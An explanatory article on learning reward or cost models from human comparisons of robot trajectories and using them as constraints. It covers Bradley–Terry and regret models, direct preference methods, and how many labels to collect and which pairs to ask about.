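# Learning a preference model from human comparisons of trajectories and using it to constrain an agent

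## Comparing trajectories, learning a score and limiting the agent

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine what people want by having them choose between examples of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program fits a model that predicts which of two recordings a person would pick. The model does this by giving each recording a score, and it can also score behaviour that nobody has watched. In the best-known work, the machine learns to behave in ways that make the score as high as possible. The score can also serve as a limit, so that the machine pursues some other aim while avoiding behaviour that people would rank low.

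### A robot in a room

A wheeled robot has to reach a door on the far side of a room with hazards on the floor, including loose cables and a puddle. The robot is the *agent* and the room is its *environment*. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which here means its position, heading and speed, and the locations of nearby hazards. It then takes an *action*, a command to its motors, and ends up in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. One run across the room produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of the robot's states and actions. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory.

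Each step of a trajectory can have both a *reward*, which is higher the better the step serves the task, and a *cost*, which is higher the less safe the step is.

Researchers mostly run such robots in simulation. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, MuJoCo is a general-purpose physics engine for jointed structures such as robots. Google DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and released it as open source in 2022. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of MuJoCo tasks that keep reward and cost separate. It extends Safety Gym, an earlier collection from OpenAI.

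One of those tasks, Goal, closely resembles the room. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards on the floor at the easier level and ten at the harder one. The reward at each step is a constant times the decrease in the robot's distance from the goal, with a bonus on arrival. Entering a hazard adds to the cost but doesn't change the reward, so nothing in the reward discourages a straight path through the puddle.

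The robot's owner watches two segments and says which is better, or that they tie. This answer is a *preference label*. A *preference model* is fitted to many labels and predicts which of two trajectories a person would prefer. It contains a *learned reward*, which gives each step a score. It adds up the scores in each trajectory and converts the difference between the two totals into a probability using the Bradley–Terry model. If the labels concern safety alone, the fitted score can be a *learned cost*, where higher means less safe. A *threshold* is the score at which behaviour stops being allowed.

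A simulator computes the true reward exactly, so a program, called a *simulated labeller*, can answer the comparisons instead of a person. It costs little to run and can answer comparisons indefinitely, but good results with one are weaker evidence of how the method would work with human labellers than they may seem.

### Why ask for a choice

Suppose the owner wants the robot to "move sensibly". Distance to the door does not measure that. A penalty for touching the puddle comes closer, but a robot that skims the puddle's edge at full speed, or jerks about, could still avoid the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly matches the intention often produces behaviour that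 satisfies the formula but not the person. Combining several aims in one formula makes the problem worse, because the aims differ in importance. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to state some aims as constraints, such as the comfort of a room's occupants when a program controls the heating.

The owner could instead show the robot what to do, which is reasonable for a simple robot. The Point robot in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has one control for turning and one for driving, so a person with a joystick could steer it round the hazards. But few people could demonstrate a walk for Doggo, a four-legged robot in the same collection, because they would have to set twelve joints at once. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli started from this difficulty in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). An expert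 who cannot produce the behaviour may still recognise it, or tell which of two attempts comes closer. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana argue in *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) that expert demonstrations are generally too expensive to collect in large numbers, and that an agent with only a few to follow learns a narrower range of behaviour.

While running their project, Christiano and colleagues observed that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons between two clips than consistent scores, especially for robot movement. Their controlled test instead used a simulated labeller that could report a segment's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, models trained on comparisons did much better than models trained on those totals, probably because rewards vary so much in size that the totals are hard to fit. Human inconsistency therefore explains only part of the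 advantage of comparisons there. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better, so the case for comparisons is unsettled outside robot movement.

A drawback of comparisons is that a person may prefer one crossing of the room to another even when both are unacceptable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about written answers, where the chosen one is often merely better than the alternative shown.

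### From an automated expert to paid contractors

Learning from comparisons of trajectories predates its well-known use with neural networks. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues proposed showing an expert trajectories long enough to reveal how often a policy visits each part of its environment. Wilson and colleagues used shorter trajectories. Their agent presented two that began in the same state, and the expert indicated which was closer to the desired behaviour.

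They used the answers to infer the policy the expert had in mind, rather than a reward. They assumed that the expert would prefer whichever trajectory was closer to what this target policy would have done from the same starting point, and would make more mistakes when the two were almost equally close. The program used the answers to work out which policies were probable targets, and could then choose its next question where two of them would behave differently. It learned the target in all four test problems: swinging up a two-link robot, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. The expert in these tests was a program rather than a person. It held a hand-designed target policy and compared trajectories exactly as the learner assumed, so the test was about as favourable as possible.

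Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with neural networks and with people. One network holds the policy and another holds the learned reward, and three processes run side by side:

- the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total learned reward;
- a program cuts pairs of segments, one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person;
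- the reward network refits itself to all the answers so far.

As the agent improves, people compare segments of its newer behaviour, and their judgments update the learned reward. The segments usually start in different states because the researchers did not assume they could reset the agent to any state. This makes the judgments harder to interpret, because a segment may look better only because it started in a better state.

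The method was tested on eight simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo and seven Atari games. Contractors did most of the labelling after reading a description of one or two sentences, and one of the researchers did it for two of the robot tasks. On the robot tasks, the method did nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the results with simulated labels are averages over several, so the comparison between human and simulated labels is rough. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by labelling clips themselves. The method is intended for tasks like this, where no reward function is available.

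Lambert traces a line from this work to language models, for which developers began collecting preferences between pieces of text in 2019, and then to ChatGPT. Robotics researchers have continued to collect preferences between trajectories. *CRED* (2026), a paper on choosing informative comparisons, still asks people which of two trajectories they prefer, essentially the same question as in 2012.

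### A goal or a limit

Christiano and colleagues used the learned reward as a goal to maximize, with no score that counted as good enough. In the room, this could go wrong even with accurate labels. If people give the best marks to smooth movement well clear of the hazards, a robot might get the highest total by circling smoothly in an empty corner and never reaching the door.

When the same score is used as a constraint, it only has to stay on the allowed side of a threshold while the robot tries to reach the door quickly. Circling in the corner would satisfy the constraint but earn no reward.

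One could also try to get both by adding a fixed penalty for hazards to the reward, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In an invented example, the robot has 1,000 steps, the goal moves each time the robot reaches it, and each arrival earns one point. The short way takes 50 steps, four of them in the puddle, so the robot makes 20 trips and spends 80 steps in the water. The way round takes 70 steps and allows 14 trips. With a penalty of 0.05 for each wet step, the short way earns 16 points against 14, and the robot drives through the puddle. With a penalty of 0.1, the short way earns 12, and the robot goes round. The better route changes at a penalty of 0.075, which the owner could work out only by already knowing how both routes perform. With a very large penalty, a robot that enters the water by accident early in training may learn to stand still.

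Ray, Achiam and Amodei built their case for constraints on this problem in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A designer has no way to compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. And a penalty that gives a safe robot at the end of training may do little for safety along the way. Their alternative is to state the level directly. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_c(\pi)$ for its average total cost. The agent then has to

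$$\text{maximise } J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where a person chooses the limit $d$. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. OpenAI illustrates it with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision: the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. In the room the owner might allow ten wet steps per 1,000. Because the limit applies to an average total, it would still leave space for two short cuts through the puddle.

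Critics reply that constraints only move the problem, because somebody must still write the cost function and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues answer that methods which learn a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They conjecture that a learned cost would carry over better from one task to another. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling the next, whereas a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. The argument is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, since the costs in Safety Gym are hand-written. When OpenAI released the software, it listed combining constraints with human preferences among the open problems. The critics are right that learning does not remove the risk of error, since a learned cost can be wrong about a kind of floor that no labeller saw.

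A preference score learned from comparisons poses a further difficulty because, unlike a count of wet steps, it has no natural zero or unit. The score can rank one crossing above another, but someone still has to decide the minimum score for an acceptable crossing.

### Where the limit acts

A limit can act on **exploration**, the stage when the agent tries things out. Hussonnois and colleagues limit exploration in an agent that receives no task and teaches itself a variety of *skills*, variants of a policy that behave differently from one another. They point out that a robot exploring this way with a kitchen knife may discover how to hurt someone. Their method uses the learned reward to find regions that people prefer and steers the agent's practice towards them. The robot in the room would develop its skills mostly on clear floor, with little practice among the cables. They tested the method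 on two-dimensional navigation and on MuJoCo robots.

A limit can also apply to **training**, by determining which policies are acceptable results. The constrained problem above has this form. In their survey of constraint formulations, Wachi, Shen and Sui describe maximising expected reward under safety constraints as a prevalent approach. A policy that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken it many times while learning. This matters much more for a real robot than for a simulated one, so Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training alongside the cost of the finished policy.

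Lastly, a limit can act on **execution**, after the policy has proposed an action and before the motors move. Ray and colleagues cite earlier systems in which a person overrides unsafe actions, and others that learn to correct actions that would lead to an unsafe state. The check can cover a whole plan if the robot has a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action. The robot simulates several routes to the door, scores each one with the preference model, and discards those on the wrong side of the threshold. The check depends on the prediction as well as the score, so a route that looks dry in the world model may still run through the puddle. The check also doesn't change the policy, so the robot goes back to the short way if the check is switched off.

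## Fitting a score to pairwise comparisons

Applying a threshold requires a score, and the standard way to get one from preference labels has hardly changed in nine years. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots on crowdsourced labels and still starts from the two formulas that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

### From a label to a change in the score

A neural network takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns the learned reward $\hat r(s,a)$. To score a segment $\sigma$, the program runs the network on every step and adds up the results:

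$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

The Bradley–Terry model then converts the difference between two segments' totals into the probability that the labeller prefers the first:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. It equals 0.5 when the totals are equal and approaches 1 or 0 as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

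Training also needs a measure of how badly a prediction missed. Write $\mu=1$ if the labeller chose the first segment and $\mu=0$ if the labeller chose the second. The *cross-entropy loss* for that label is

$$-\big[\mu\log\hat P+(1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P)\big],$$

with natural logarithms. In words, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. Minimising the total over all labels amounts to finding the scores that make the whole set of answers most likely.

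Suppose the robot goes round the puddle in one segment, and the network's scores for that segment add up to 1.2. In the other it clips the edge, and the scores add up to 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that the owner prefers the first. The loss is 0.37 if the owner does prefer the first and 1.17 if the owner prefers the second.

The derivative of the loss is $\hat P-\mu$ with respect to the first total and $\mu-\hat P$ with respect to the second. When the owner agrees with the model, training raises the first total and lowers the second, with a gradient of magnitude 0.31 for each. When the owner disagrees, training does the reverse with a magnitude of 0.69, so an unexpected label has more than twice the effect of an expected one. Once the model is nearly certain, further agreement has almost no effect.

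A label covers a whole segment, so training pushes the score of every step in it equally. If the owner rejects a segment because of one wet step, the scores of its dry steps fall too. Only other comparisons can separate the wet steps from the dry ones. Dry steps appear in both preferred and rejected segments, so the pushes on their scores roughly cancel, while wet steps appear mostly in rejected segments. The network usually gives similar inputs similar scores, so it extends this pattern to floor that no labeller has seen.

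The labels do not determine the zero point of the score, because adding the same amount to every step changes no prediction for segments of equal length. They also do little to determine its spread if the labeller never errs, because once the model ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all the scores by ten lowers the loss further without changing the ranking. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. They also penalise large network weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Finally, they train several networks on different random samples of the labels and average the rescaled scores.

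### Ties, unanswerable pairs and mistakes

The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues could also answer that two segments were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A tie enters the loss as $\mu=0.5$, half a vote for each segment. In the puddle example, a tie gives a loss of 0.77 and a gradient of size 0.19 that moves the two totals closer together. The gradient reaches zero when the totals are equal, where the loss is 0.69. Counting a tie as two half votes is a convention, because the Bradley–Terry formula assigns no probability to ties.

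Ties still carry information, and Christiano and colleagues consider them useful as long as they are not too common. Yuan and colleagues code a tie as 0.5. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes ties in its data format, but its printed loss has terms only for the two outright preferences, so a tied pair would have no effect. When the model is used to limit an agent, it seems better to keep ties, because a tie is the only answer that trains the model to give the same score to two crossings the owner finds equally acceptable.

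Christiano and colleagues leave "cannot compare" answers out of the data. This is reasonable because these answers provide no obvious training target, but the excluded pairs are unlikely to be a random sample. People probably choose this answer most often in confusing situations, so the model has to extrapolate there.

The logistic function already allows for inconsistency on close pairs. It makes almost no allowance for a slip of the finger, which can happen just as easily when the right answer is obvious. Suppose the totals differ by 8, so that the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.9997. One wrong click costs a loss of 8 and pushes the scores with almost the greatest possible force. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which replaces $\hat P$ with

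$$0.9\,\hat P+0.05.$$

The loss from a single label can no longer exceed 3.0, and the gradient from that wrong click falls from nearly 1 to about 0.006. The 10% is an assumption that helped in early experiments, not a measured error rate. The assumption also has a downside for safety, because if the model mistakenly scores a dangerous segment far above a safe one, a label correcting the mistake has just as little effect.

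Careful annotators can still disagree because they value different things. Yuan and colleagues use locomotion labels from a pool of 100 annotators, some of whom may care about speed and others about smoothness. A single network averages these preferences. *PrefMoE* instead has four scoring components and another network that sets the weight of each one for a given trajectory. With human labels, it had the highest average result in each of three groups of simulated tasks, though no method won on every task. But the weights depend only on the trajectory, not on the person judging it, so when two people give opposite answers about the same pair, the model still gives a single probability between them.

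### Do people add up rewards?

Adding up scores assumes that people judge a segment only by what happens inside it, and don't care when in the segment it happens. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall when the clip ends. In the second, the car avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, yet most people would presumably choose the second.

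They propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the logistic function applies to the difference in regret, with the lower regret more likely to win. If nothing in the environment is random, the regret of a segment is the value of its starting state, minus the reward collected, minus the value of its final state.

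Suppose the robot loses one point for every step until it reaches the door, which is ten steps away. In one clip it takes three steps towards the door, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips earn −3, so the summed-reward model predicts that people pick each clip equally often. The first clip leaves the robot seven steps from the door and has a regret of $-10-(-3-7)=0$. The second leaves it thirteen steps from the door and has a regret of $-10-(-3-13)=6$. The regret model gives a probability of 0.998 that a person picks the first.

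Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep, with a small cost for each move. They drove the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The average loss in predicting these preferences was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

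The regret model did better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted individual answers well. A model that always gave the chosen segment a probability of 54% would get a loss of 0.62, and one that always gave it 57% would get 0.57. Better evidence against summed reward is that, among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to choose the segment that had improved the van's position more.

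The researchers also used the labels to learn rewards and then computed the best policy for each. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. If anything, the comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than a random policy.

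Knox and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that labels based on summed reward can fail to reveal the best action. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but if the prize drops to 9, the safe action is better. A labeller who always picks the higher total gives the same answers in both cases (winning beats safety, and safety beats losing), so no number of labels can reveal which action is better. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret always identify a reward with the correct set of best policies. Labels based on summed reward are more informative from a person who sometimes errs than from a simulated labeller that never does, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two outcomes are.

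### What has been found since

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people could learn to judge the way a program assumes they do. In the same van game, showing each segment's summed reward or regret on screen moved people's answers towards whichever figure they saw. This isn't a practical method, because it requires knowing the true reward. Teaching people to work out the figure themselves also moved their answers within that game, with ten people in each group. Only the training in summed reward carried over to a different game. Even there, regret fitted the answers of untrained people better than summed reward fitted the answers of people trained to use it.

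The easiest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small, statistically significant shift towards summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Closer agreement with the assumed model also did not always improve the learned reward. In the van game, the summed-reward model learned a worse reward from the labels of people trained to compare totals than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the model's difficulty in identifying the reward.

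It also remains unclear whether people judge the decision or its expected result. The original van game had no randomness, so regret made the same predictions as a model in which people judge how much better off the segment left the van. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels with random exits to tell the two models apart. A question intended to make people think about expected results moved their answers significantly towards regret instead. All of this evidence comes from simple grid games whose rewards the researchers had explained to the participants, so it does not show how people judge a walking robot when nobody has told them what to value.

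Other models fall between the two accounts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model from Marklund and Van Roy in which people judge a segment by the reward inside it plus the reward they expect after it ends. A program that fits only the summed reward inside each segment to these choices can count a promising position as good in itself. *SP3O* (2026) also includes the value of future behaviour in its preference model, but makes fewer assumptions than the regret model.

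Summed reward is still the default because it is simpler to fit and most earlier work builds on it. Calculating regret requires the best possible policy for the current reward estimate, and that estimate changes with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using policies computed in advance and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call such methods brittle and doubt that they would work far beyond grid worlds.

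The difference matters when the score is used as a constraint. If people judge by regret and the program fits sums of per-step scores, the best-fitting score for each step is minus its regret. When a robot in the middle of the puddle takes the shortest route out, its steps have zero regret, so they get the top score even while it is still in the puddle, and a robot dawdling on dry floor scores lower. Such a score is a reasonable guide to good decisions but a poor guide to which parts of the floor are acceptable. An owner who wants to limit where the robot goes would do better to ask labellers about outcomes, even though people may find it more natural to judge decisions.

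### When some moments count more

Regret keeps the sum but changes what goes into it. Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the sum itself. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, give the reason: a person may attend to one part of a clip and ignore the rest. Preference Transformer replaces the plain total with

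$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment up to step $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the segment as a whole. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes both. Suppose three moments score 0.5, 0.5 and −0.8, the last being a skid. The plain total is 0.2. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the total is −1.1, and the skid decides the comparison.

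An and colleagues used Preference Transformer as a baseline on simulated robot tasks, with between 100 and 500 human labels per task. On six sets of recorded walking and running, policies trained on its scores averaged 67.8 on a standard scale, compared with 82.7 for the same training algorithm using the true reward. Results on some tasks varied greatly between runs. The researchers also found that its scores matched the true reward poorly on a hopping task. This mismatch isn't conclusive evidence against the scores, because the labellers were following a description of good behaviour, such as keeping balance, and their judgments may not have matched the simulator's reward formula.

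Models of this kind have become more common. *PrefMoE*, for example, scores each moment from a window of recent steps when it is used to train a policy. This can capture things a single state doesn't show, such as jerky movement, but it also makes a limit harder to inspect. If each state and action had its own score, the owner could colour a floor plan to see which areas fall below the threshold, but when the score depends on history, the same spot may be acceptable after a slow approach and unacceptable after a fast one.

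### Training the policy without a separate score

Hejna and colleagues take the regret account further and do without a learned reward. They work in a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. For the best policy $\pi^*$ in that setting, minus the regret of an action is $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The program can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the preference formula. Leaving out the discount on later steps,

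$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-\alpha\big(\sum_{\sigma^1}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\sum_{\sigma^2}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\big]}.$$

The same cross-entropy loss now trains the policy directly. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and two segments of two steps each, the policy might give the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.2, and those in the other segment 0.5 and 0.1, whose product is 0.05. The predicted probability of the label is then 0.2/(0.2+0.05), or 0.8. Training makes the preferred actions more likely relative to the others.

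Many policies fit a limited number of labels equally well, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. In the example, products of 0.02 and 0.005 would also give 0.8. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment's term less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, including opening a drawer and pressing a button. A simulated labeller compared 64-step segments using regret estimated from an expert policy, so the labels followed the method's assumption that preferences depend on regret. When every pair of segments was labelled and the policy could read the exact state, contrastive preference learning did better on all six tasks than a method that first learned a reward. With camera images as input and far fewer comparisons, the two methods were about equal on most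 tasks. Contrastive preference learning trained 1.6 times as fast on images and needed less than a quarter as many parameters.

An and colleagues achieved a similar result with a different method, using human labels. Their program first learns to predict which segment a person would prefer, without scoring individual steps. It then trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments and less like the others. On the walking and running tasks, this averaged 78.8, compared with 67.8 for Preference Transformer with the same training algorithm as before. The preference predictor needed an extra penalty because, without one, its predictions could change sharply between two almost identical segments. A safety check built on such a predictor would have the same weakness.

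Language models are also commonly trained directly on preferences. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, a popular way to do this, is a special case of their method in which segments are one step long and begin in the same state. Lambert devotes one chapter to such direct methods and another to learned rewards.

Direct training is a disadvantage for a constraint because it produces no separate score to limit. The policy combines everything the labellers cared about. With a separate score, the owner can keep the limit and change the task, or tighten the threshold and train again.

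$\log\pi(a|s)$ is unsuitable as the score, even though the policy supplies it for every action. The probabilities in each state have to add up to one, so they reflect how an action compares with the others in that state, not whether the state is acceptable. In the middle of the puddle, the policy might put a probability of 0.9 on driving straight out, which gives a score of −0.1. On open floor, where four directions are equally good, each gets a probability of 0.25 and a score of −1.4. A threshold between these scores would allow the step in the puddle and reject every step on open floor.

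Yang and colleagues partly solve this problem. They too skip the separate reward model, partly because the Bradley–Terry rewards they fitted on simulated walking tasks bunched together in the middle of the range, where a small change in a threshold could reclassify many states. Their program first learns a general description of states and actions from unlabelled recordings, then uses the preference labels to find a direction in that description for the policy to follow. Their derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features in the description. If so, one could recover a score for any state and action from the direction, although they use the direction only to choose the policy.

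## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones to ask for

Published experiments on simulated robots have used as few as 50 comparisons for one task and as many as 20,000.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. For one Atari game, five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

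Later work tried to get more out of each label. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gives the agent varied behaviour to show before the first question and reuses the agent's past experience. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested PEBBLE with simulated labellers that make different kinds of error. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) built on PEBBLE and added protection against overfitting to a small set of labels. The 2017 and 2021 entries below are included as history.

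| Work | Task | Labels per task | Labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (historical) | Eight robot tasks, 1.5-second segments | 700 | Human | Close to training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (historical) | The same eight tasks | 1,400 | Simulated | Slightly better than training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (historical) | Seven Atari games, 1.7-second segments | 5,500 | Human, about five hours | Mixed |
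| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (historical) | Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers, under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 (historical) | Two walking tasks, 50-step segments | 500 to 2,000 | Simulated | PEBBLE did fairly well with correct labels, often poorly with wrong ones |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 (historical) | Two robot-arm tasks, 25-step segments | 10,000 to 20,000 | Simulated | The same pattern |
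| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Running; walking on two legs; walking on four | 100; 200; 1,000 | Simulated | On average 88% of the score from the true reward |
| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Pressing a button; opening a window; sweeping an object into place | 100; 100; 4,000 | Simulated | On average 100% of the score from the true reward |
| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Hopping, learned from recordings | 500 | Human | 85.3, against 83.1 for a standard algorithm using the true reward |
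| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Four new movements | 50 | Human | Videos only |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Six sets of walking and running recordings, 200-step segments | 2,000 | 100 annotators | 84.3 on the standard scale |

With the same labels on the same six simulated tasks, PEBBLE averaged 53% of the score obtained with the true reward, and STAR averaged 94%. A robot can match the true reward's score and still fail sometimes; STAR's robot arm opened the window in 65% of trials. The four movements learned from 50 human labels each were a march, a prowl, a backflip and a high jump, and nobody scored them. Taken at face value, the backflip needed one eighteenth as many labels as in 2017.

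Label budgets measured with simulated labellers are probably too low for people. On most of the 2017 robot tasks, a human label was worth between half and one simulated label. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Even these ratios may overstate the value of labels from an owner who wants a robot to "move sensibly", because the contractors had written rules that closely tracked the true reward and the owner would have none. For the two-legged robot, for example, the contractors were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use height as a tie-breaker.

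### What drives the number

A choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information, or 1.58 bits if ties are allowed. Without ties, ten answers can separate at most 1,024 candidate scoring rules, and only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half. A labeller who picks the wrong segment 10% of the time supplies at most 0.53 bits per answer, and one who is wrong 30% of the time supplies at most 0.12. Predictable answers also provide little information. If the model can already predict an answer with well-founded 95% confidence, asking yields less than 0.3 bits on average.

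The model needs more information from comparisons when it has more behaviour to tell apart. The true rewards in the 2017 robot tasks were simple formulas of distances, positions and velocities, and 700 labels were enough. The Atari models took screen images as input, and 5,500 labels gave mixed results. In STAR, the number of labels ranges from 100 for pressing a button to 4,000 for sweeping an object into place.

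Clip length also affects how many comparisons are needed. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the clip, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this held. On the robot tasks, single frames would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Whole trajectories take longer to judge. Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories, and the 2017 experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

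The agent's behaviour also changes as it learns, so early labels go out of date. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the labels from an untrained policy, then reduced the rate of questions, halving it by the time the agent had taken two million steps. Lee and colleagues tested both decreasing and increasing rates, and in most of their tasks neither did much better than a constant rate.

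### Choosing the pairs

The simplest program draws pairs at random from the agent's recorded behaviour. If the robot spends most of its time on open floor, most pairs show two stretches of open floor, and the owner gets into the habit of pressing "tie".

Christiano and colleagues looked for better questions in the disagreements between the networks that make up their learned reward. Their program:

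1. draws ten times as many random pairs as it will ask about;
2. has each of three networks predict the answer to each pair;
3. sends people the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the owner prefers the first segment. At least two of them are badly wrong, and an answer will help correct them. If all three give 0.5, the segments may be equally good. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so if we had only a single network and it predicted 0.5, we couldn't tell ignorance from a likely tie.

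The evidence for choosing pairs this way is mixed. In tests with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks, and they describe it as a crude approximation to asking the question with the highest expected value. In Lee and colleagues' tests on four-legged walking, choosing pairs by disagreement, or by the uncertainty of a single network, beat random choice. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible took longer to run and did no better than random choice. A labeller who could declare ties declared more of them on the uncertain pairs, yet the agent still learned more, which is another reason to keep ties in the data.

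One possible reason for the failures is that the networks' predictions differ on strange behaviour the agent will never repeat. An answer about a robot spinning on its back, for example, improves the model's predictions for behaviour that doesn't affect the agent's decisions. QPA, a method from 2024, addresses this mismatch between the questions and the current policy.

Taking new pairs from the current policy matters more than the exact rule for choosing among them. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, the model captured just part of the true reward, and the agent exploited its errors. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally went on indefinitely. Fresh labels would have trained the model to assign low reward to these rallies.

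### Before the first question

An untrained robot mostly jitters near its starting point, and comparing two clips of jittering teaches the model very little. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period in which the agent seeks variety and receives no labels. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the agent's reward for reaching state $s$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert,$$

where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states in a sample of its experience. Returning to familiar floor brings a low reward, and reaching an unvisited corner brings a high one. After 10,000 steps of this, the recordings are likely to contain real differences for the owner to judge.

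PEBBLE's other change is to rescore all its stored experience whenever it updates the reward network. Learning from stored experience reduces how much new experience the agent needs, but without rescoring, the stored experience would carry scores from earlier versions of the network. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with a modernised version of the 2017 method and gave both the same period of varied exploration and the same rule for choosing pairs. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks, so varied exploration alone does not explain its advantage.

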